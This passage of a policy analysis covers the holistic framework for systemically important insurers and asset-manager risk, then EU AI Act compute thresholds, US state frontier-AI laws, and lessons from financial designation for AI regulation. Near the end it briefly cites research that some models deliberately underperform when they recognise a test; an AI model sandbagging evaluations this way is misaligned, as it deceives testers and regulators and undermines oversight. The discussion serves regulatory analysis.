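### How the holistic framework works

In November 2019, the IAIS adopted the holistic framework to replace it. According to BIS's *The Holistic Framework* (2020), supervisors watch for three main weaknesses: a shortage of cash, links with the rest of the financial system, and services that others could not easily replace.

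The first is a yearly monitoring exercise. Supervisors send the IAIS data on whole national markets, which together account for more than 90% of the world's insurance premiums. The IAIS also scores the largest international groups individually. The IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2025) explains that a group qualified in 2025 if it had either more than $65 billion of assets and at least 5% of its premiums from abroad, or more than $215 billion of assets and any premiums from abroad. Supervisors could add other groups.

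National supervisors also apply a common set of policy measures, such as requiring insurers to plan for cash shortages and limit their exposure to single counterparties. If monitoring reveals a danger, supervisors discuss it at the IAIS and can make an insurer strengthen its finances. The IAIS checks whether countries have put these common measures into practice.

| | Insurer list | Holistic framework |
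|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nine companies | The whole sector, with 56 groups scored individually in 2026 |
| Source of danger | One insurer's failure | One insurer's failure, or many insurers behaving alike |
| Consequence | The same package for each listed insurer | Measures that depend on the insurer and the risk |
| What the public sees | Names | Totals for the sector |

The score is still calculated from 13 indicators in five categories, but there is no cutoff above which an insurer faces a surcharge. The combined score fell by 1.2% in 2024 and rose slightly in 2025. According to the IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026), the largest increases were in interconnectedness and in the category that covers the risk of forced sales.

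The IAIS compared insurers and banks on the indicators they share, using data from the end of 2024. Banks made up 80% of the total and insurers 20%, which supports treating insurance as the smaller problem. But these shares are for whole groups, so the most important insurer could still matter more than the least important G-SIB.

On 25 November 2025 the FSB (2025) decided to keep relying on the framework and not to revive the list. The FSB may still state publicly that a particular insurer is systemically important and say which measures it considers necessary. Toshiyuki Miyoshi, who chairs the IAIS's executive committee, said the framework had proved effective (quoted on the IAIS's *Holistic Framework* page). But the IAIS designed the framework, and no large international insurer has failed since 2020, so the framework has not been tested by such a failure.

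The FSB also publishes a separate list of insurers that must have resolution plans. It grew from 13 insurers in 2024 to 17 in 2025, when Zurich, Swiss Re, Swiss Life and Athora Netherlands were added. AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial are also on it. The FSB's *Insurers Subject to Resolution Standards* explains that being listed does not make an insurer systemically important, since national authorities choose the insurers and the list concerns only planning.

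The distinction is smaller than it sounds. In guidance from April 2026, the FSB tells authorities to consider whether an insurer's failure would significantly affect financial stability or the economy, and whether others could easily take over its critical functions. These are close to the questions the old list was meant to answer, but the extra capital and the common ranking are gone.

### Do asset managers put anything at risk?

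Asset managers say designation makes no sense for them because they act as agents. They invest other people's money, and the investors bear the losses.

If an insurer has $100 billion of assets and owes its customers $92 billion, losing 10% of its assets leaves it $2 billion short. An investment fund with the same assets and the same loss stays solvent, because it owes its investors only what its assets are worth, which is now $90 billion. If the fund's manager charges 0.2% a year, it loses $20 million of annual income. If the manager goes bankrupt, a separate custodian still has the securities, and the investors can hire another manager.

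In 2013, at FSOC's request, the Office of Financial Research published a study of how the asset management industry could threaten financial stability through funds crowding into the same investments, investors rushing to withdraw, borrowing by funds, and trouble at a large manager. Unusually, the SEC invited public comments on the study, even though another agency had produced it. Fund companies complained that the study didn't clearly distinguish managers from funds, and that its figure of $53 trillion under management counted some money twice. They also noted that investors in stock funds had withdrawn only a few percent of their money even in the worst months of 2008.

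The critics were right about asset managers but too confident that funds were safe. If investors in a bond fund with 100 million shares worth $10 each cash in 20 million shares, the fund must pay them $200 million. If it can only sell its bonds at 5% below their stated value, it must sell bonds with a stated value of $210.5 million to raise the cash. The remaining 80 million shares are then worth $9.87 each, so the investors who stayed bear the loss. This gives every investor a reason to leave early, even though the fund has no debt. In March 2020 investors withdrew about $250 billion from American bond funds, roughly 5% of the total, and the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds for the first time.

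### The proposals of 2014 and 2015

The FSB and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, tried to write a method for designating other nonbanks. Their first proposal, in January 2014, called for examining any ordinary investment fund with at least $100 billion of net assets, and hedge funds with at least $400 billion to $600 billion of total positions. The second, in March 2015, added asset managers, with two possible tests: $100 billion of assets on the manager's own balance sheet or $1 trillion under management.

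Those two tests reflect the disagreement about agency. Several asset managers ran more than $1 trillion of clients' money, but few had close to $100 billion on their own balance sheets.

The test for ordinary funds selected mostly large American mutual funds with little or no debt. Long-Term Capital Management, the best-known case of a dangerous fund, was a hedge fund with less than $5 billion of investors' money in 1998. It had borrowed many times that amount and held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for its creditors to take it over. The fund would have fallen far below a net-asset threshold, but the separate test for hedge funds would have selected it.

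Designation would also have distorted competition more among funds than among banks. If a manager had to hold $2 billion of capital against a $100 billion index fund, and that capital cost an extra 5% a year, the manager would need another $100 million a year, or 0.1% of the fund. An index fund might charge 0.05%, so covering the cost would triple its fee to 0.15%. Investors could move to a rival fund that owned the same shares, and the risk would move with them.

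In July 2015 the FSB postponed work on the method until it had studied the industry's activities, and it never finished the method. Instead, in January 2017 it issued 14 recommendations on issues such as the gap between how fast investors can withdraw their money and how fast a fund can sell its assets. FSOC had already shifted its focus from asset managers to their products and activities in 2014.

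### When the manager owns the insurer

The agency argument fails when an asset manager also owns a life insurer. Apollo merged with the annuity company Athene in 2022, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. The insurer sells annuities, and its parent invests the money, often in private loans that the parent arranged. If those loans go bad, the insurer still owes its customers the full amount.

Estimates of the amount of private credit vary because they use different definitions. The FSB put the global total at about $2 trillion at the end of 2024. In the United States alone, state regulators are adding checks on $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). Nearly half of American life insurers' bonds are privately placed, a broader category that includes ordinary company bonds sold without a public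 offering (Rosanes, 2026, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*). The IAIS still considers private credit a small part of insurers' portfolios worldwide, but it expects the share to grow.

Insurers usually value these loans with models, which can delay the recognition of losses until everyone has to recognise them at once. Level 3 assets made up 22.6% of insurers' combined systemic score at the end of 2024, more than any other indicator. The IAIS expects its revised method to reduce that share. The timing is awkward, but a correction may be justified because an accounting change inflated the figure in 2023.

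Life insurers have also moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to their own subsidiaries, which makes it harder for state regulators to tell whether enough money backs those obligations, according to Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*. Reinsurance does not release the original insurer from its obligations to policyholders. If a Bermuda company takes over $20 billion of annuity obligations and can pay only $17 billion, the American insurer must cover the other $3 billion, probably when its own loans are losing value too.

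Officials disagree about how worried to be. In November 2025 the IAIS judged that systemic risk from these changes appeared limited globally (Asia Insurance Review, 2025, *International insurance association issues paper on structural shifts in life insurance sector*). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, later warned that private credit could become a systemic risk before it reached systemic size (Noonan, 2026, *Private Credit and Stablecoins Pose Risks Beyond Size, BoE Governor Bailey Warns*). Both could be right, since a global average can hide a few heavily exposed groups, and nobody has good data on the links between those groups.

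Regulators have so far taken a mostly activities-based approach. The new American checks cover credit ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, and the IAIS has agreed a common way to classify alternative assets, according to its *Insurance supervisors reach globally agreed path forward on addressing risks* (2025). Applying the checks to every insurer is sensible, because a loan is equally hard to value whoever owns it. But the checks do not fully deal with a group whose parent arranges the loans, whose insurer buys them and whose offshore affiliate reinsures the annuities. Each company may meet its own rules while all three depend on the same borrowers. Someone therefore has to examine the group as a whole, which should also have happened with AIG.

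### Using both

In 2018 the IAIS stopped speaking of activities "versus" entities because it regarded them as two sources of the same risk. Bank regulation already addresses both. Every bank must hold capital against a risky loan, and a G-SIB must hold more because its failure would do more damage to the financial system.

On this view, the choice depends on where the risk arises. Activity rules suit risks that regulators can see in a single contract or product, such as a swap without collateral or a fund that promises daily withdrawals from assets that take weeks to sell. Company-wide supervision suits risks that appear only when a company's businesses are considered together, and it also suits planning for the company's failure. Large leveraged hedge funds need both, as do insurers owned by asset managers. An index fund without debt probably needs only activity rules.

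The weakness of the hybrid approach is that it depends on national supervisors choosing to act. A G-SIB's surcharge follows from its score unless supervisors find grounds to change it. Under the holistic framework, a national supervisor must decide to act on an insurer that may be one of its country's largest companies, and other countries can only question the decision at the IAIS. Outsiders cannot apply much pressure because the individual scores are confidential. The IAIS could keep its flexible measures and still publish each group's score, as the Basel Committee publishes the figures for banks. Investors and foreign regulators could then ask why a supervisor had not responded to a rising score.

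## How do laws single out AI models or developers for extra duties?

The European Union singles out AI models, chiefly by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. California, New York and Illinois single out developers, and their strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model using a very large amount of compute and also earn high revenue. Researchers disagree about how well training compute identifies dangerous models.

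### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread through the products built on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

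Under the current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact.

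Developers can estimate training compute from a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens, the pieces of text it learns from:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity for 60 days, they perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended requiring both estimates because a large gap between them can expose misreporting.

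For models below the threshold, the Commission has to weigh the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of that part of the Act: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission bases its decision on an overall assessment of the criteria.

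### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

1. The provider, usually the developer, notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it.
2. The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the category.
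4. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, or one that meets the Annex XIII criteria. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
5. After six months, the provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.
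6. The Commission publishes a list of the models and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission, it generally cannot rely on its safeguards, just as a bank cannot leave the G-SIB list by arguing that it is unlikely to fail. A model can also leave the category as newer models surpass it. The provider of a model that barely crossed the threshold in 2023 would have a good case for rebuttal today.

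The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, so companies don't have to submit a new notification for every update. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a version released in late 2026 may get the same deadline if it descends from one of them. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because developers keep the details of training private.

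A company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which few modifications would reach.

### The duties and their enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk get no such exemptions, and must also:

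- test the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, or convince the Commission that another method is adequate.

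These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

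The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52, according to the Commission's consolidated text. It mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

The Commission does not appear to have published its list or designated any model by decision. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. The number of models covered is therefore uncertain. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models worldwide above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but some may not be on the EU market or may still be in the transition period.

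Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold the whole list. The name of a model that millions of people use is not secret, although a company may want to hide a model that is still in training. Without a published list, businesses that build on a model cannot check its status, and the public cannot see whether a provider has persuaded the regulator to leave its model out of the category.

### Where the threshold came from

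In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on all foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The December compromise placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on the most powerful.

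The negotiators did not publish how they arrived at 10^25. The Commission explained that month that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the time. In October, an American executive order had set a reporting threshold ten times higher, which probably no existing model had reached. Days after the EU deal, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented.

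A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". But the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a threshold set at the compute of the largest training run would be 1–2% of the compute of the largest run three years later.

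The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the regulator to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

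### Compute and revenue in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

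| Duty in California | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
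| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such risks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm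 Morrison Foerster.

The revenue test spares universities and small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid most of the California duties.

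### Is training compute a good filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, with tests of the model then determining which safeguards it needed.

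Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to support such thresholds. Newer models often outperform much larger, older ones. For example, Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Cohere made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), although it had an interest in lighter rules for developers.

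Hooker's examples show that a fixed amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. They are weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter, because they compare models from different years. A regulator looking for this year's most capable models could still start with this year's largest training runs.

Reasoning models create a more serious problem for the filter. They work through a problem at length before answering, so some of their ability comes from computation during use, which a measure of training compute does not include. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the model underlying its R1 reasoning model with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and further training brought the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. That is less than half the EU threshold, yet in January 2025 R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on many mathematics and programming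 tests.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's output, creates another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to generate examples with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on those examples. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, even though it has gained some of the ability of a model trained with twenty times the threshold. New York's legislature anticipated this gap and explicitly covered some distilled models in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025.

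A fixed compute threshold misses some capable models while covering a growing number of ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list but make it easier for efficient models to stay below it.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the technology, which Erben and colleagues suggest setting at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning expected a rule like this to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the rule could release all its rivals from their duties even though their models were no safer.

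Regulators could also measure capabilities directly. One proposal in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines the results of many standard tests into a single measure of capability. This would identify R1 and distilled models, but only after they had been trained, whereas regulators can be warned by a compute estimate before training starts. Another study in the collection proposed taking a model's reach into account. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that this could bring more providers under the rules and require regulators to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation.

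The Act already allows for these ideas, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold based on its capabilities or reach. The flaws in the compute test would do less harm if the Commission used that power.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large developers as companies instead of starting from their models. One possible trigger would be spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

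The argument for regulating developers rather than individual models has two parts. First, training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, as reasoning models show. Second, many of the dangers are not specific to any one model. A developer may fail to protect its research from spies, or use a powerful system internally for months before selling it. Rules that take effect when a company releases a model come too late to address these dangers, and rules for individual models barely address how well the company is run.

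A spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, and companies could not easily avoid it by dividing the work among several smaller models. The state laws already require company-wide frameworks and, in California, reports on internal use, but these duties apply only once a company has trained a frontier model.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of danger, which weakens the proposal. A maker of self-driving cars could spend $1 billion a year on AI without building a general-purpose model, so the law would need a further test to exclude it. An efficient developer could build a dangerous model for much less. A law could cover both big spenders and efficient developers by applying to any general-purpose developer that meets either a spending test or a capability test. California instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet both of its tests, which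 keeps the number of companies small but lets a developer avoid those duties by falling short on either test.

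## What does financial designation teach about designating AI models?

Since 2011, regulators have learned much about what goes wrong when rules single out a few financial companies. Most of those lessons apply to AI because they concern how to set a threshold for designation and what companies do to stay below it. Lessons about how much protection to require apply poorly, since AI has no long record of losses and no safeguard that works like capital.

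| Feature | Finance | AI | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Harm if the bank fails | Capability, as a proxy for harm | Partly, since use matters as well as capability |
| Fixed thresholds | Grow stricter as the economy grows | Catch more models but miss efficient ones | Yes, but indexing solves only half the problem |
| Relative scores | Hide growth in total risk | Hide growth in total danger | Yes |
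| Gaming | Shrinking at year-end | Staying below the compute line | Yes, but averaging would not help |
| Graded burdens | Five buckets | One line in the EU | Yes for testing, less for security |
| Court challenges | MetLife won | The Commission could face similar arguments | Yes, under different legal standards |
| Case-by-case powers | FSOC's have gone unused since 2014 | The Commission has a similar power | Yes, as a warning |

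### Who has drawn the comparison

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, matches six parts of bank regulation with AI counterparts. One counterpart is a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", modelled on G-SIBs, for laboratories whose failure or compromise would affect the whole AI sector. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also cites the G-SIB rules and suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance.

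Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare AI developers with banks to argue for regulating the company. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

*Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that Greg Jensen, an investment chief at the hedge fund Bridgewater, would apply bank-style supervision to any company with more than about 5% of American or global AI computing capacity. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants to copy a financial regulator rather than a designation method. That regulator is the body that American brokers fund to oversee themselves.

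In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticise the EU's AI Act by comparing it with research on finance. They argue that finance researchers look for systemic risk in the links between institutions, while the Act ties it to the capabilities of individual models.

Much of the remaining comparison, including the parallels with year-end reporting and the MetLife case, is inference from how the two sets of rules work.

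### Capability as a stand-in for harm

The Basel score uses a bank's business with others to estimate the harm its failure would do. Training compute is a less direct indicator of harm, because it suggests how capable a model is, and capability in turn suggests what the model could do if someone misused it or it malfunctioned. Under a recital in the EU's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of both capability and systemic risk, but a measure may predict one well and the other poorly.

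Mehta proposes a measure that includes how people use the model:

Effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. These two models are invented:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Autonomy | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large research model | 2 × 10^26 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^24 |
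| Smaller, widely used model | 2 × 10^25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 × 10^24 |

The smaller model ranks higher, although it used a tenth of the compute. Mehta would assign highly capable models a minimum reach, because a developer can quickly connect an isolated model to the outside world. The formula is a reasonable way to organise the evidence, but nothing shows that halving a model's reach offsets doubling its compute.

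The bank criteria also highlight customers who all depend on one supplier. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a model behind many financial firms' AI agents meets the usual tests for a critical supplier, and that it becomes a more valuable target for attackers as more firms rely on it. Training compute does not measure this dependence. A list of individual models also cannot easily capture several small models that share a flaw, just as the G-SIB list largely misses clusters of similar banks.

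### Thresholds that drift

The Fed's fixed coefficients raise a bank's surcharge even if the bank grows only as fast as the economy. Similarly, a fixed compute threshold eventually covers models that are no longer exceptional. About 24 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with 81 above 10^26.

The drift is much faster in AI. If the largest training run quadruples in size every year, a compute threshold drifts as far in one year as the Fed's coefficients would in 28 years of 5% growth. The Fed took eleven years to propose an update. After two years without an update, an AI threshold would fall to a sixteenth of its original level relative to the largest run.

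Indexing, the Fed's remedy, would solve only part of the problem. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that the compute needed for a given level of performance tends to fall quickly. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP today to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and better methods cut that amount by two-thirds each year.

| | Today (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
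| Compute needed for the dangerous capability | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Threshold indexed to the largest training run | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years, the fixed threshold is 27 times too high to catch every model with this capability, and the indexed one is about 1,700 times too high. Indexing makes sense for banks because a larger economy can absorb a larger failure, but training larger models does not make a country better able to survive an epidemic. An indexed threshold can identify the most advanced models, but regulators would need a separate test, tied to a fixed level of danger, for capabilities such as help with weapons.

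### Ranking models against each other

The AI Act already ranks models in a sense, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A ranking helps a regulator with few staff because it keeps the list of designated models short and updates automatically.

But it also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem", which would be familiar to bank supervisors. An older model can lose its status when newer ones overtake it, even if its risks and uses have not changed. Risk can also rise without changing the ranking. If every leading model learned to carry out cyberattacks unaided, their ranking would stay the same, just as Basel scores would if every bank doubled its derivatives.

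This flaw is tolerable in banking because every bank must meet a minimum capital ratio, whatever its rank. Providers of general-purpose models outside the EU's systemic-risk category must meet documentation and copyright requirements, but not the category's requirements to test for dangerous behaviour. Ranking models would be safer if all models above some level of danger had to undergo basic testing, and the ranking decided only which ones needed more.

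Mehta's formula has a similar weakness because it measures a model's autonomy and reach relative to the leading model. If the most popular model has 500 million users, a model with 50 million has a reach of 0.1. If the leader grows to a billion users, the smaller model's reach falls to 0.05 and the formula's result for it halves, though it could do as much harm as before.

Jensen's 5% test could select at most 19 companies from one total, and it would not need updating as computing capacity grew. But it would select the owners of data centres, and might miss a developer that rents its computers. According to 杨's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, Jensen would also consider limiting how much computing capacity one company can own. Such a limit would address concentration more directly than designation would, but it would not make any particular model safer.

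### Ways to stay below a line

Banks can lower their scores by shrinking for a few days around year-end, because most Basel indicators measure only what is outstanding at that point. Developers cannot temporarily reduce training compute because it is a running total that never falls, so averaging it over the year to prevent such reductions would achieve nothing.

A developer can instead stop training early or exploit uncertainty about which compute counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the law should count compute twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. If a developer needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP and has to repeat a fifth of the work, its total is 8% above the EU threshold if the repeated work counts and below the threshold if it doesn't. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because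 each used less compute.

Bank rules offer two useful precedents. Regulators can treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that doing the same for AI would stop a developer from dividing its spending among affiliates. Mehta cites a second rule, which limits how far a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes that AI developers publish their own risk estimates beside standard ones so that auditors could see the difference.

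Capability tests avoid the arguments over compute but create a worse incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggers new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Mehta cites research showing that some models can deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. A bank's derivatives, by contrast, do not change when an examiner counts them, although the bank may misreport them. AI regulators therefore have even more reason than bank supervisors to use independent testers.

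### One line or several buckets

A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the presumption of systemic risk by cutting its training compute by a tenth. The incentive to do so would be weaker if duties increased in small steps, as in the Fed's proposal for narrower score bands.

Capital is easy to grade because it is a single number. Testing can also be graded, by the number of hours or the testers' access to the model. Mehta would multiply each tester's hours by weights for independence and access. If a fully independent team spent 1,000 hours using only the model's public interface, with an access weight of 0.2, its work would count as 200 weighted hours. If such a team had full access, 400 hours would count as 400. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, but weighting by access is sound because testers can learn more in an hour when they can examine the model's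 internal workings.

A developer can run half as many tests, but some duties are harder to scale down. Half the usual protection against theft, for example, may be no protection at all. The better lesson from the buckets is to set common minimum standards for security and incident reporting, and to increase outside testing with the model's capability and reach. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proposes a charge that would add another gradation by rising with reliance on a shared model.

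### If a developer went to court

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on a larger one's output, and 40,000 businesses in the EU register to use the small model. The company sues after the Commission designates the model under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models that meet the main test.

EU courts generally leave complex technical judgements to the Commission unless it makes a manifest error, but they check its facts and reasoning. They also apply the principle of proportionality, which forbids measures that go further than necessary. Although they would not apply the American "arbitrary and capricious" standard, the three questions from the MetLife case still help show where the decision might be vulnerable.

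Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. If the Commission relied mainly on the 40,000 customers, the company could argue, much as MetLife did about FSOC, that it had departed from its guidelines without explanation. The EU's Court of Justice expects authorities to give reasons for such departures. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the model performed nearly as well as the leading ones, or if it had openly revised its guidelines beforehand.

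The company could also argue that the Commission had not shown enough harm. Unlike FSOC, the Commission has the help of a legal presumption, because the Act presumes that a model with more than 10,000 registered business users has a high market impact. But counting users, like adding up exposures to MetLife, measures how many could be affected and not how badly. If the 40,000 businesses use the model to draft emails, its failure would do little harm. The Commission would need to describe a path to serious harm, for example by showing that the model finds exploitable flaws in common software about as often as the leading models do. Hacker and colleagues read the Act as requiring this evidence of systemic risk in addition to advanced capabilities.

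Collyer's ruling on cost relied on a debatable reading of the word "appropriate", but proportionality applies to EU decisions generally. The company could argue that a lighter measure would have been enough. The Commission could reply that the legislature had already weighed the burden when it attached duties to the category. The Commission would be unwise to repeat FSOC's position that cost was irrelevant.

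A numerical test leaves less to argue about. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The retailer Zalando challenged its designation, largely over how the Commission had counted its users, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025.

### Powers that need a fresh case each time

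The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold could correct many flaws in the compute test, but FSOC's record shows how easily such a power can go unused. FSOC's review of MetLife took over a year, and a developer might replace its model before a review that long ended. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff.

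The Commission has some advantages. It does not need the votes of seven officials, and its scientific panel can alert it to a model. Its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so a few months without a designation prove little.

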